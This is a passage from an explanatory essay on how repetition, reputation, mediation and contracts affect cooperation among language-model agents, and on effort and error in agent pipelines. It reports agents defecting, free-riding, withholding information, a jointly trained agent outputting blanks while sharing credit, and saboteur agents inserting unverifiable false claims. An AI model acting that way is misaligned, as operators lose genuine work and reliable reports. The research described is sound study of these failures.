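| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. Repetition did better than reputation in all four dilemmas. In the traveller's dilemma, reputation did no better than having no mechanism. Repetition also did better than contracts in the trust game.

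### How mediators and contracts work

Suppose the two code reviewers can each hand their decision to a scheduling tool. If both do so, the tool reviews carefully for both. If only one does, the tool skims on its behalf. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, if B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too but only 1 by skimming on its own, because the tool then skims for B. If B skims on its own, A gets 1 whether it delegates or skims. Delegating is never worse than skimming, and neither reviewer needs to remember the other.

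A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose the reviewers agree that anyone who reviews carefully collects 2 points from the other. Careful review is then better for A whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 2 by being careful, because the transfers cancel, and 1 by skimming, because A gives B 2 of its 3 points. If B skims, A again gets 2 by being careful and 1 by skimming.

In the experiments, the agents proposed mediators and contracts and then voted on them, and one good proposal was often enough. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best option and then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

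Contracts divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.450. Unlike repetition, mediation and contracts depend on somebody outside the game to carry out the mediator's plan or collect the payments.

### What theory predicts

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among self-interested agents. Each mechanism can stabilize any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, such as mutual cooperation in place of mutual defection. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round. The proof uses strategies that cooperate until somebody deviates and then go back to defecting.

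The full proof for reputation requires the records of former partners and a history that goes back to the first round. Without former partners' records, reputation has the same weakness as image scoring, so agents may prefer not to punish defectors. With three rounds of history, as in the experiments, both versions of reputation have only the weaker guarantee that no agent gains by deviating from the expected course of play.

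Universal defection also remains stable under every mechanism, so the theorem doesn't predict which outcome the models will reach.

The strength of the incentives doesn't explain the results either. A defection stays on the record for three rounds. Weighted by their chance of taking place, those rounds count as 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95 rounds. In the traveller's dilemma, an agent that undercuts its partner gains 1 point and loses 3 × 1.95 = 5.9 through punishment. In the trust game, a trustee that keeps everything gains 10 points and loses 6 × 1.95 = 11.7. The trustee therefore has a much weaker incentive to cooperate, yet reputation worked best in the trust game and worst in the traveller's dilemma.

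### Is reputation harder to read?

Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that agents find some mechanisms easier to understand than others. A contract states the new payoffs outright, whereas an agent has to interpret a record before it can predict what its partner will do and decide how to respond.

Some evidence supports this. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons models gave for their choices. Under reputation, 58 per cent of explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players, far more than under any other mechanism. *The Memory Curse* (2026) also reports that longer recall reduces cooperative intent in language-model agents.

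Changing the length of the record gave mixed results. The next table uses the same scale for the prisoner's dilemma.

| Rounds shown | Chance of another round | Repetition | Own record | Former partners' records too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

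Three rounds of history worked less well than two and no better than four. The longer records of former partners did not consistently reduce cooperation, and in two of the five settings cooperation was higher with them.

Two other findings suggest that difficulty reading the records is not the whole explanation. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the first round, before there was any record to read. In the stag hunt, where agents had no reason to defect, the same kinds of long records did not stop them from cooperating. They averaged at least 4.9 points out of 5, slightly more than with repeated partners.

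The table also shows that agents shown only a partner's own record did worse as the chance of another round rose, although a higher chance should have made cooperation more attractive. The scoring may partly explain this. Tewolde and colleagues weighted each round by the chance of reaching it, so the first round makes up about 30 per cent of the score when the chance of another round is 0.7, but little more than 10 per cent when it is 0.9. If cooperation starts high and then declines, the score falls as that chance rises, even if the agents behave in the same way.

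### Defectors in a mixed population

Repetition also protects cooperators in a way that reputation doesn't. Two cooperative agents that stay together can keep cooperating however badly the others behave, while agents that change partners eventually meet the defectors. The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected, and these defections went on their own records. A later partner shown only those records could see that both sides had defected, but not whether the model's defection was justified.

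Even with repeated partners, the average score depends heavily on the mix of models. Tewolde and colleagues calculated how it would change if users gradually switched to the models that earned more, while each model kept behaving as before. Over 1,000 steps, the average under repetition rose from 0.587 to 0.992 as models such as GPT-4o lost users. The average reached 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. Without any mechanism, it fell from 0.072 to 0.021 because defectors did better than GPT-4o.

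The researchers could not run this calculation for reputation, because its payoffs don't come from separate match-ups between models. So reputation might also work well in a population without the weaker models, as gossip did in several of Zhu and colleagues' single-model populations.

Tewolde cautions that CoopEval compares particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. This limitation matters most for reputation, because the agents saw past actions but had no agreed rule for judging them. In Zhu and colleagues' study, giving ratings an agreed meaning changed o4-mini's behavior substantially, so a marketplace that explains its ratings might do much better than either version of reputation in CoopEval.

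### Small models and fixed opponents

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, also tested how the same models respond to direct experience and to reputation. The five open-weight models they tested have only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current frontier models.

In the direct test, each model played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against opponents with fixed strategies. Generous opponents always cooperated after the model cooperated, and sometimes after it defected. Extortionate opponents never cooperated after the model defected and only sometimes after it cooperated, so they earned more than a partner that kept cooperating. The table shows how much more each model cooperated with generous opponents than with extortionate ones, and how much less it cooperated after an opponent exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

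| Model | More cooperation with generous opponents (points) | Less cooperation after exploitation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33 | 47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12 | −28 |

The top three are reasoning models. Jung and colleagues conclude that reasoning models adapt to their partners while ordinary instruction-tuned models comply passively. Olmo doesn't fit this pattern because it barely distinguished between opponents.

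Cooperating with an extortionate opponent isn't necessarily a mistake. A model that always cooperates with the harsher of the two extortionate opponents earns about 1.9 points per round in the long run, because that opponent cooperates about 64 per cent of the time. A model that always defects against it earns 1. The prompt told models to maximise their total score, so putting up with extortion was better than constant retaliation. Jung and colleagues compare the models with people, who often punish extortion even when doing so lowers their own score. Llama and Gemma look passive by that standard, but a low score in the first column doesn't show that a model plays badly.

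### A reminder about the long run

Qwen3-8B's written reasoning suggests why it sometimes stopped cooperating with generous opponents. It assumed that its opponent would cooperate with a fixed probability p. Cooperating would then earn 3p in the current round and defecting 4p + 1, so defecting always looked better. The calculation leaves out how defecting would affect the opponent's next move.

Jung and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the model that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total score. The gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous and extortionate opponents rose from 53 to 80 points, mostly because it kept cooperating with the generous ones. Llama, the only other model given the reminder, barely changed. Their summary compares Qwen's 80 points with the average of 29 for all three reasoning models instead of Qwen's own 53, which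 makes the effect look nearly twice as large as it was.

The reminder seems to have made Qwen better at reciprocating with partners that returned its help, but it didn't make Qwen consistently maximise its total score. Qwen's cooperation with extortionate opponents still collapsed quickly, although cooperating would have earned it more.

A missing reminder is unlikely to explain why reputation did badly in CoopEval, because the prompts for both repetition and reputation already told agents that their actions would be visible in future rounds and might influence other players.

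### Scores for strangers and anonymous groups

Jung and colleagues tested reputation by having each model play a series of single-round games with strangers. The model saw each stranger's score, from −5 to 5, and recent choices. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. Even small models can therefore use a simple score, which gives some support to the idea that CoopEval's records were hard to read.

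In half of these games, the prompt said that the model's choice would go on a public record. In the other half, the choice was anonymous and could have no later consequences. Being told about the public record raised cooperation by 12 points in reasoning models and 4 in instruction-tuned ones. The models responded much more strongly to the stranger's score, so much of their cooperation probably wasn't an attempt to build a reputation.

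These results don't establish that the models respond more to reputation than to direct experience, because the reputation test compares extreme scores shown in a prompt, while the direct-experience test compares strategies that the model has to infer over 30 rounds. Neither test shows whether cooperation would last if all the agents could adapt to one another.

In another experiment, five copies of a model formed a group, and each pair played ten rounds. Agents saw past results without names, so they couldn't recognise anyone from an earlier match. The researchers then told two of the five to be forgiving and to keep cooperating. Cooperation among the other three rose by 14 points in the Qwen groups, 12 in the DeepSeek groups and 1 in the Olmo groups, but fell by 12 in the Llama groups and 9 in the Gemma groups.

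Jung and colleagues describe the increases as a spillover from the forgiving agents. But each of the other three agents now played two of its four matches against forgiving agents, so it may just have returned their cooperation in those matches. Separate figures for matches among the three would show whether they also treated one another better.

### A market with eighteen traders

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested a wider range of mechanisms in a simulated market. Its eighteen agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 and were instructed to maximise their own utility, with no obligation to cooperate. Each agent produced one of three goods. Producing a unit lowered its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. Agents bartered with a limited set of neighbours. An agent that received an offer could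 accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return.

The market ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, the researchers added four agents that always defected. They added four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, when defectors made up 16 of the 34 agents. The table shows the average total utility of the original agents.

| Mechanism | What it added | Total utility |
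|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral party carried out the trade if both sides delegated | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents saw reputation scores and could drop or seek partners | 1,352 |
| Governance | A regulator warned, fined and suspended offenders | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Nothing | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents could sign agreements with a penalty of 6 for breach | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone saw a score for each agent | 1,105 |
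| Complaints | Victims could pay to bring a case | 852 |
| Sanctions | Agents could pay to punish others | 685 |

Utility stayed positive under every mechanism, so the market never collapsed, but mediation was the only mechanism under which utility rose in each successive 50-round period as defectors joined. Agents used mediation for 58 per cent of trades. It was already ahead of the other mechanisms in the first 50 rounds, so its advantage didn't come only from protecting agents against the added defectors.

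Ng and Shen ran each mechanism only once. In later tests of mediation, they replaced the fixed defectors with language-model agents instructed to sabotage the market. The original agents' utility rose by 14 per cent under the first version of the instructions and fell by 13 per cent under the most effective one. The most effective version had the saboteurs mention real trades and add false claims about the traders' motives that other agents couldn't check. Since utility sometimes rose even under sabotage, small gaps between single runs mean little. Mediation's 29 per cent lead over communication alone is more convincing, as are the poor results for complaints and sanctions.

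Mediation did well in both the market and CoopEval, but contracts did well only in CoopEval. In CoopEval, a signed contract changed the payoffs of a single game, and the agents had no way to trade outside that game. In the market, agents who wanted a contract had to propose, review and sign a separate one for each deal, and they could trade directly instead. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 under communication alone, and breached 21 per cent of the contracts that came due. The two results are compatible because contracts can change incentives effectively and still be too cumbersome for everyday trade.

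The weak result for reputation is harder to compare with CoopEval's. Every agent in the market remembered its past dealings with each partner, even when the only mechanism was communication. The experiment therefore tested whether a public score adds anything to direct reciprocity, not which of the two works better. The score was also slow to expose defectors. It started at 1 and lost a tenth of its value with each defection, so an agent still had a score of 0.53 after six defections in a row.

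Network rewiring also used public scores, and it did 22 per cent better than scores alone. Ren and colleagues' experiments did not establish whether reputation helps mainly because agents can leave bad partners. The rewiring result comes from a single run, so it can't settle that question, but it suggests that a marketplace should let agents respond to a bad rating by choosing another partner.

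## Chains in which help is passed forward

Repeated meetings and public records both work by leaving an agent worse off if it refuses to help. In a chain, the agent that receives help can't return it, so a selfish agent has a reason to help only if the effects of its choice eventually reach it.

### Help that goes round a loop

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled the most favourable case in 1989. The members of a group stand in a loop, and in each round every member can give up c so that the next one gains b.

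Boyd and Richerson considered two strategies. In pay-it-forward reciprocity, an agent helps the next agent if the agent behind it helped it in the previous round. This requires no information beyond the agent's own experience. In reputation-based reciprocity, an agent helps the next agent if that agent helped the one after it. This requires the agent to see how its neighbour treats someone else.

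A simplified version of the model shows when the first strategy holds up. Suppose five agents, A to E, all follow it and start by helping. In round 1, A refuses to help B and saves c. B has received nothing, so it refuses C in round 2. C then refuses D in round 3, D refuses E in round 4, and E refuses A in round 5. A loses b, but only four rounds after it saved c. In a loop of n agents the delay is n − 1 rounds, and the chance that the game lasts that long is w multiplied by itself n − 1 times. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing if

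wⁿ⁻¹ ≥ c/b

With two agents, this is the condition for tit-for-tat. The threshold is the same for an agent that stops helping permanently, because it saves c every round but loses b every round from the nth onwards.

| w | Expected rounds | Largest loop if b = 3c | Largest loop if b = 10c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 22 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 110 | 230 |

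With b = 3 and c = 1, a loop can have up to 11 members at w = 0.9 but only two at w = 0.5. Doubling the expected number of rounds roughly doubles the largest possible loop, while the benefit would have to more than triple to have the same effect.

A single mistake does fairly little damage in a loop. If B misses one handover because its connection fails, the gap travels round the loop indefinitely, but each agent goes without help in only one round out of five. The average payoff falls from 2 to 1.6, whereas for a pair playing tit-for-tat it falls from 2 to 1. But each further mistake adds another gap, until nobody helps.

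### Weak links

The condition assumes that every agent passes help on whenever it receives it and never otherwise. Suppose instead that receiving help raises an agent's chance of helping by only d. A's refusal then has a weaker effect at each step, and the condition becomes

(wd)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ c/b

Affonso's reciprocity index measures something similar to d for pairs of agents. If models passed help on as reliably as they returned it in Affonso's games, a loop at w = 0.9 could have up to five members if all of them ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but only two if they ran on GPT-5.4. But the index comes from direct exchange, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small lapses add up.

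An agent that never helps and an agent that always helps both have d = 0, and either one completely removes the others' selfish reason to help. The agent that never helps breaks the loop. Suppose instead that D always helps E. If A refuses B, the refusal is passed along as far as D, but D still helps E and E still helps A, so A saves c and loses nothing. The same is true for B, C and E.

Boyd and Richerson's second strategy avoids the long delay. If A refuses B in round 1, E can see it and refuse A in round 2. The condition is then w ≥ c/b for a loop of any size. But D sees E refuse A and refuses E in round 3, and the refusals spread backwards round the loop. The rule has the same flaw as image scoring, since it treats E's justified refusal like A's selfish one.

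Both strategies also have a problem that short loops don't solve. Once A has refused to help B, B can save c by refusing C, but in a loop that meets the condition B will later lose more than c, so B would do better to help C anyway. If B reasons this way, A loses nothing by refusing and so has no reason to help. The loop works only if agents follow the rule out of habit, or something like gratitude, even when they would do better to help despite having been refused.

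Boyd and Richerson concluded that indirect reciprocity is likely to matter only in small groups whose members interact closely.

### When the chain is open

Removing the link from E to A turns the loop into an open chain. If A refuses to help B, the loss passes to C, D and E but never reaches A. A saves c, so it has no selfish reason to help, whatever the value of w and however large the benefit.

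The second strategy does no better in an open chain, even though most agents have a donor that could punish them. Nobody gives anything to A, the first agent, so nobody can withhold anything from it, and A refuses to help B. B then receives nothing whatever it does, so it loses nothing by refusing C. The same reasoning applies to C and then to D.

Someone outside the chain could prevent this by rewarding A with at least c for each round in which it helps B. A would then have a reason to help, and it could make its help depend on how B treats C. A pipeline of AI agents is usually an open chain, so its operator would have to supply that reward or rely on agents that help without one.

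### Why passing help on needs support

In many groups, an agent can pass help on to anyone it meets, so the group is neither a loop nor a chain. *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) uses a simple model to show why agents that pass help forward do badly in such a group.

Let x be the share of agents that pay help forward, while the rest, the defectors, never help. At any moment, a fraction h of the pay-it-forward agents are willing to help because the last donor they met helped them. They help regardless of who the recipient is, so everyone receives x × h × b on average. Pay-it-forward agents also lose h × c by helping. With b = 3, c = 1, x = 0.8 and h = 0.5, a pay-it-forward agent earns 0.7 and a defector earns 1.2. The gap is always h × c. Raising b or adding more pay-it-forward agents doesn't close it, because defectors benefit just as much.

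Nowak and Roch (2007), in *Upstream reciprocity and the evolution of gratitude*, concluded that pay-it-forward reciprocity needs another mechanism to support it. It can "hitch-hike" on direct reciprocity, as they describe it. Someone who feels grateful usually helps the person who helped them, but sometimes misdirects that help to a third person. If the returned help is valuable enough, the habit survives even though some help is wasted on strangers.

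How much help comes back to the agent that starts a chain depends on how the agents are connected. Suppose that each agent that receives help has a 90 per cent chance of passing it on to a randomly chosen contact, possibly the agent that gave it. Agent A is deciding whether to start a chain by helping agent B.

- In a group of 100 where everyone is in contact with everyone, the help has about an 8 per cent chance of ever returning to A. With b = 3 and c = 1, A gives up 1 and can expect about 0.25 back.
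- In a very long line where each agent can help the neighbour on either side, the chance is about 63 per cent, and A can expect about 1.9 back.

In the line, B gives directly back to A 45 per cent of the time, so most of the help A gets back is direct reciprocity. A also does better in small groups. If everyone is in contact with everyone else, A breaks even in a group of 19 and loses in any larger one.

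Pay-it-forward agents can also do well if they mostly meet each other. Suppose that an agent is paired with its own type with probability r and with a randomly drawn partner otherwise. Pay-it-forward agents then earn more than defectors if r is greater than c/b, a condition with the same form as Hamilton's rule. *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity* examines networks in which similar individuals tend to form links.

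Barta, McNamara and colleagues (2010), in *Cooperation among non-relatives evolves by state-dependent generalized reciprocity*, report that passing help forward can evolve among unrelated animals when their willingness to help depends on their own internal state. They point out that direct and reputation-based reciprocity need mental abilities that are demanding for animals. The argument has some force for AI agents without lasting memory, which can't recognise a partner but can still react to the quality of the work they receive.

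### Adding agents that check reputations

Reputation can also support pay-it-forward reciprocity. Dubey and Chakraborty add a third type of agent, which helps only recipients with a good reputation, judged as in the simple version of image scoring.

Let y be the share of these reputation-based agents and g the fraction of pay-it-forward agents with a good name. Pay-it-forward agents now receive an extra y × g × b, which defectors don't get because everyone knows they never help. They earn more than defectors if

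y > (h/g) × (c/b)

An agent's reputation reflects whether it helped last time, so g should be close to h. The reputation-based agents then need to make up more than c/b of the population. This threshold is a third when b = 3 and c = 1, and a tenth in Dubey and Chakraborty, who set b at ten times c.

They then simulated finite populations on networks in which every agent had the same number of contacts. Each linked pair met about once per generation, so there was little opportunity for direct reciprocity. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to have their strategies copied. The researchers compared three ways of moving from one generation to the next, and the results depended heavily on the choice.

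| What changes between generations | Cooperation without reputation-based agents | Effect of adding them on cooperation | Effect on the share of pay-it-forward agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents are replaced, and everyone starts with a good name and willing to help | Near zero in most networks | Higher | Higher |
| About a tenth of agents may switch strategy, but everyone's name and willingness are reset | Near zero in most networks | Higher | Higher |
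| About a tenth may switch, and only newcomers are reset | Near zero in large groups | Higher | Lower |

In the first two versions, the two types of reciprocator work well together. A pay-it-forward agent that starts out willing to help earns a good reputation. Reputation-based agents then help it, which keeps it willing to help others. In large populations under the second version, pay-it-forward agents outnumber the reputation-based agents that protect them. Reputation-based agents lose their good reputations when they refuse to help defectors, while pay-it-forward agents keep theirs because they pass help on to anyone.

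In the third version, a pay-it-forward agent that meets a defector stops helping, and its bad reputation carries over from one generation to the next. Reputation-based agents can't tell it from a defector, so they refuse to help it, which gives it even less reason to start helping again. Reputation-based agents come to dominate most populations. Cooperation is still higher than without them, though it declines as the population grows.

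The two forms of reciprocity therefore do not always support each other. Reputation raised cooperation in all three versions, but it helped pay-it-forward agents only when the whole population regularly got a fresh start. A marketplace with a permanent log is closest to the third version. In such a marketplace, an agent that passes on bad treatment as readily as good could ruin its reputation by reacting once to a bad partner.

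The prevalence of pay-it-forward agents also depended on how many contacts each agent had. They were most common with two or three contacts when there were no reputation-based agents, and with three to about five when there were. Having few contacts lets pay-it-forward agents form clusters and keep helping one another, while having many exposes them to more defectors. When each agent has exactly two contacts, the agents form a ring, but help can go both ways, unlike in Boyd and Richerson's loop.

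Sasaki and colleagues combine the two forms in a single strategy, in which an agent that has received help passes it on but uses reputation to choose the recipient. Such agents can coexist stably with free riders, without repeated meetings or a network of neighbours. *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* (2025) extends the model to giving games with more than two players. Dubey and Chakraborty object that the original model also includes agents that always help, and that these may be sustaining the reciprocators. They leave such agents out of their own simulations.

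### People paying it forward

People pass help forward even when, in theory, they have nothing to gain. Dufwenberg and colleagues (2001) compared this with direct reciprocity in a game for four people, A, B, A′ and B′. A and A′ each received 10 points, worth 8 Israeli shekels apiece, and could give some away. The experimenters tripled each gift, so a gift of 5 from A gave B 15 points. B then decided how much to give in turn, and the experimenters did not triple this second gift.

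In the direct version, B's gift went back to A. In the indirect version, it went to A′, and the gift from B′ went to A. This formed a loop of four people, but each person chose only once, so nobody could be punished for keeping everything. People still gave, and only slightly less than in the direct version.

Other experiments suggest limits to cooperation through passing help forward. Dubey and Chakraborty cite Horita and colleagues (2016), who describe it as transient, and Schnedler (2022), who reports evidence against emotion as its cause. The title of *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity* indicates that people may also pass on harm. Reputation seems to encourage people to pass help on, as it does in the models. Sasaki and colleagues mention an experiment in which people became more likely to do so when others could reward them for it.

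### GPT-4 in the same game

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, had GPT-4 play B in the four-person game and randomised how much it had received. GPT-4 was a leading model at the time and is now several generations old. It gave away about half, whether the points went back to the agent that had helped it or to a stranger. Leng and Yuan found no significant difference between the two versions and concluded that GPT-4 passes help forward about as readily as it returns it.

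A simpler explanation of the result is that B tends to split whatever it has equally, and would give away half of its points even if they had come from a lottery. Ruling this out would require a version of the experiment in which B receives the same number of points without anyone having been generous.

Leng and Yuan's other findings make the simpler explanation quite likely. They had GPT-4 sort the reasons the players wrote down, and the most common were fairness and a wish to repay trust. In a separate game with no earlier act to reciprocate, GPT-4 could keep 800 points or split them equally with another player, and it split them 87 per cent of the time. It split them less often when the other player had first done it a favour, though the study's table and text give different figures for the drop.

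The same study tested reputation with ten GPT-4 agents that took turns as donors and recipients over six rounds. Each gift was worth 4 Swiss francs to the recipient. Recipients that had helped as often as they had refused got help about half the time, and those with better records got it more often. Donors gave more than 90 per cent of the time when a gift cost them 1 or 2 francs, about half the time when it cost 3, and rarely when it cost 4. The reputation test is better evidence of reciprocity than the pay-it-forward test, since the same donors treated recipients differently according to their past behaviour.

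Vallinder and Hughes cite the study as showing that GPT-4 engages in both forms of indirect reciprocity. The evidence is fairly good for the reputation-based form but weak for paying it forward.

Leng and Yuan (revised October 2024) told eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI that another player had helped or mistreated either the model itself or a third party. All the models except Mistral 7B helped more after good behaviour. The effect was largest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reached at most about 20 percentage points in the Llama models and Mixtral. Several models, including GPT-3.5, responded about equally to good treatment of themselves and of others, whereas people usually respond more to how they themselves are treated. These tests compare direct with reputation-based reciprocity and do not measure whether a model that has received help passes it on.

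### The missing comparison

GPT-4 made a single decision in the pay-it-forward test, and the chain ended with its gift. The outcome over several steps depends on the rules as much as on the model. If each agent passed on half of what it received, a gift of 16 points would shrink to 1 after four handovers. If the experimenters also tripled every gift, it would grow by half at each step.

None of the later experiments discussed so far compares current models in a chain with current models in a pair. Jung and colleagues' anonymous groups come closest, because how one partner treated an agent could affect how that agent treated the next partner. But the published averages don't separate this effect from direct reciprocity.

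A direct comparison would be cheap to run. The same model could play the donation game in a pair, in a loop and in an open chain, with the same payoffs and the same stated chance of another round. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, a loop of 12 is just too long for a self-interested agent, so the arrangements should separate three kinds of agent:

| How the agent decides | Pair | Loop of 12 | Open chain |
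|---|---|---|---|
| By its own expected payoff | Helps if its partner reciprocates | Refuses | Refuses |
| By whether it received help | Helps if it was helped | Helps if it was helped | Helps if it was helped |
| Always helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

The experimenters would also have to make the first agent refuse to help in some runs, to distinguish agents that pass help on from agents that always help.

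## Effort and error in pipelines of AI agents

The researcher agent in the four-stage pipeline can read all twenty documents or only three. Like the first agent in an open chain, it gets nothing from the stages after it, so the theory of reciprocity suggests that it will cut corners. The argument goes as follows:

1. Careful work costs the researcher something.
2. The writer, which benefits from careful work, cannot repay it.
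3. Nobody records who did what, so careless work cannot damage the researcher's reputation.
4. The researcher has no other reason to work well.
5. The researcher will therefore do as little as it can, and so will the later stages.

A working pipeline has an operator, unlike the chains in the models. The operator chooses the agents' instructions and rewards, and can make any of the four premises false.

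### Who bears the cost of careful work

The argument holds only if the researcher's instructions or training give it a reason to save computation, such as a budget or a reward for short answers. Otherwise, the researcher has no reason to avoid reading seventeen more documents.

Agents may do poor work even when good work has no downside for them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes agents that withhold information from others although they would lose nothing by sharing it.

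### Sharing the reward

The writer can't repay the researcher, but the operator can reward every stage when the final report is good. Suppose careful research takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of value and adds 3 units to the value of the report. If four agents share that added value equally, the researcher gets back only 0.75, so it is better off skimming. With two agents it gets 1.5, and with three it breaks even. Equal shares therefore encourage careful research only in short pipelines, just as help returns to the giver only in short loops.

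During training a reward is just a number, so the operator doesn't have to divide it among the agents. If each agent receives the full 3, careful work is worthwhile in a pipeline of any length.

Even so, training with a common reward can produce agents that do very little. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this as a recurring failure, in which one agent contributes almost nothing but receives equal credit. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found an example in ReMA, a system in which one agent directs the reasoning and another carries it out. After joint training, the second agent often produced blank outputs and contributed less than before training. Instructions against trivial answers only partly solved the problem.

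An agent that outputs a blank may not be trying to save effort. If both agents get credit whenever the final answer is right, training can reinforce a blank that happened to come before a right answer.

### Logs and trained helpfulness

An operator can easily log each stage's output under the name of the agent that produced it. This affects the researcher's incentives only if somebody acts on the log, for example by replacing agents that do poor work. The log must also show the quality of each agent's work. If it shows only how much computation each agent used, the operator may end up keeping the agents that skim.

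The claim that the researcher has no other reason to work well is the weakest part of the argument. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so an agent told to read twenty documents may read them all without considering what the writer can do in return.

But effort may still depend on what the other agents do. People tend to put in less effort as their team grows, which psychologists call social loafing. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) looked for a similar effect in language-model agents that could not exchange messages. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied a game in which agents contribute to a pool that must reach a target. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 all contributed less than their fair share when they played with five generous agents running on Grok 4.20. The Gemini and Claude agents stopped once the pool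 reached the target, when further contributions would have added little. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed less from the start, which looks more like free-riding. Qwen3-235B did not reduce its contributions in this way.

The argument is therefore fairly strong if a different company runs each stage and pays for its own computation, but weak if one operator runs every stage and asks only for good work.

### Errors that spread without any unwillingness

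Honest mistakes accumulate across a pipeline, so poor results don't show that agents are withholding effort. If each of four stages has a 5 per cent chance of introducing an error, and later stages never correct one, the final output is error-free 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). With ten stages, the figure is 60 per cent.

Errors can also become harder to find as they move along. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describe four forms that an error takes in a pipeline for financial analysis. Their example concerns Boeing, whose cost of goods sold was $63.1 billion:

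- **Raw fact:** a researcher agent reports the cost as $71.2 billion.
- **Derived figure:** an analyst agent uses the false number to calculate that costs rose by 8.3 per cent.
- **Narrative:** a writer agent explains the rise by disruptions in the supply chain.
- **Invisible:** a reviewer agent, which has no source documents, finds the reasoning sound and approves the report.

At the start, anyone with Boeing's accounts could have spotted the mistake by comparing two numbers, but by the end a reader would have to trace the explanation back to the percentage and then to the original figure.

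Singh and Pawar tested a pipeline of GPT-4o Mini agents on 140 questions about company filings. They altered 346 figures in the researcher agent's output before it reached the analyst agent, changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40 per cent. Because Singh and Pawar introduced these errors themselves, the errors did not come from any agent's unwillingness to make an effort.

They then looked for the errors in each stage's output in two ways. GPT-4o searched for suspicious claims without access to the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

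| Output of | Found by GPT-4o (%) | Found by the program (%) | Found by either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Analyst | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Writer | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Reviewer | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

Detection fell most between the researcher and the analyst, and the reviewer made little difference. The decline may overstate how much harder the errors became to detect, because some of them probably disappeared from the text. In a later run without checks, 96.8 per cent of the false figures appeared in the researcher's output but only 60.7 per cent in the final report.

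Other models also looked for errors in the researcher's output without seeing the filings. Llama 3 70B found 51.4 per cent of the errors and Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0 per cent. Current frontier models might do better, but a reader without the source has little reason to suspect a wrong figure that falls within the normal range.

### Where to place checks

In another experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the same kind of pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with checks either after every handover or only at the end. Each check was a program that compared figures with reference values.

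| | No checks | Check at the end | Checks between stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived (%) | 60.7 | 58.4 | 16.2 |
| Reports with no surviving false figure (%) | 18.6 | 20.0 | 68.6 |
| Internal consistency (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Checks between stages cut the survival of errors by 42.2 points compared with a check at the end. The check at the end improved on no checks by only 2.3 points. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

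The experiment doesn't quite support this, because the checks differed in more than timing. The checks between stages passed corrections to the next agent, while the check at the end could only flag errors in a finished report, so it could hardly have reduced the number that survived. In the first experiment, the program still found 67.1 per cent of errors in the reviewer's output. A final check that could send a report back for correction would probably do much better, though correcting the report might mean rerunning the earlier stages.

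Most of the benefit came from the first check, which caught 75.4 per cent of the errors. The check after the analyst caught 51.7 per cent and the one after the writer caught 10.7 per cent, but most of these were errors the first check had already found. All three together caught 76.9 per cent.

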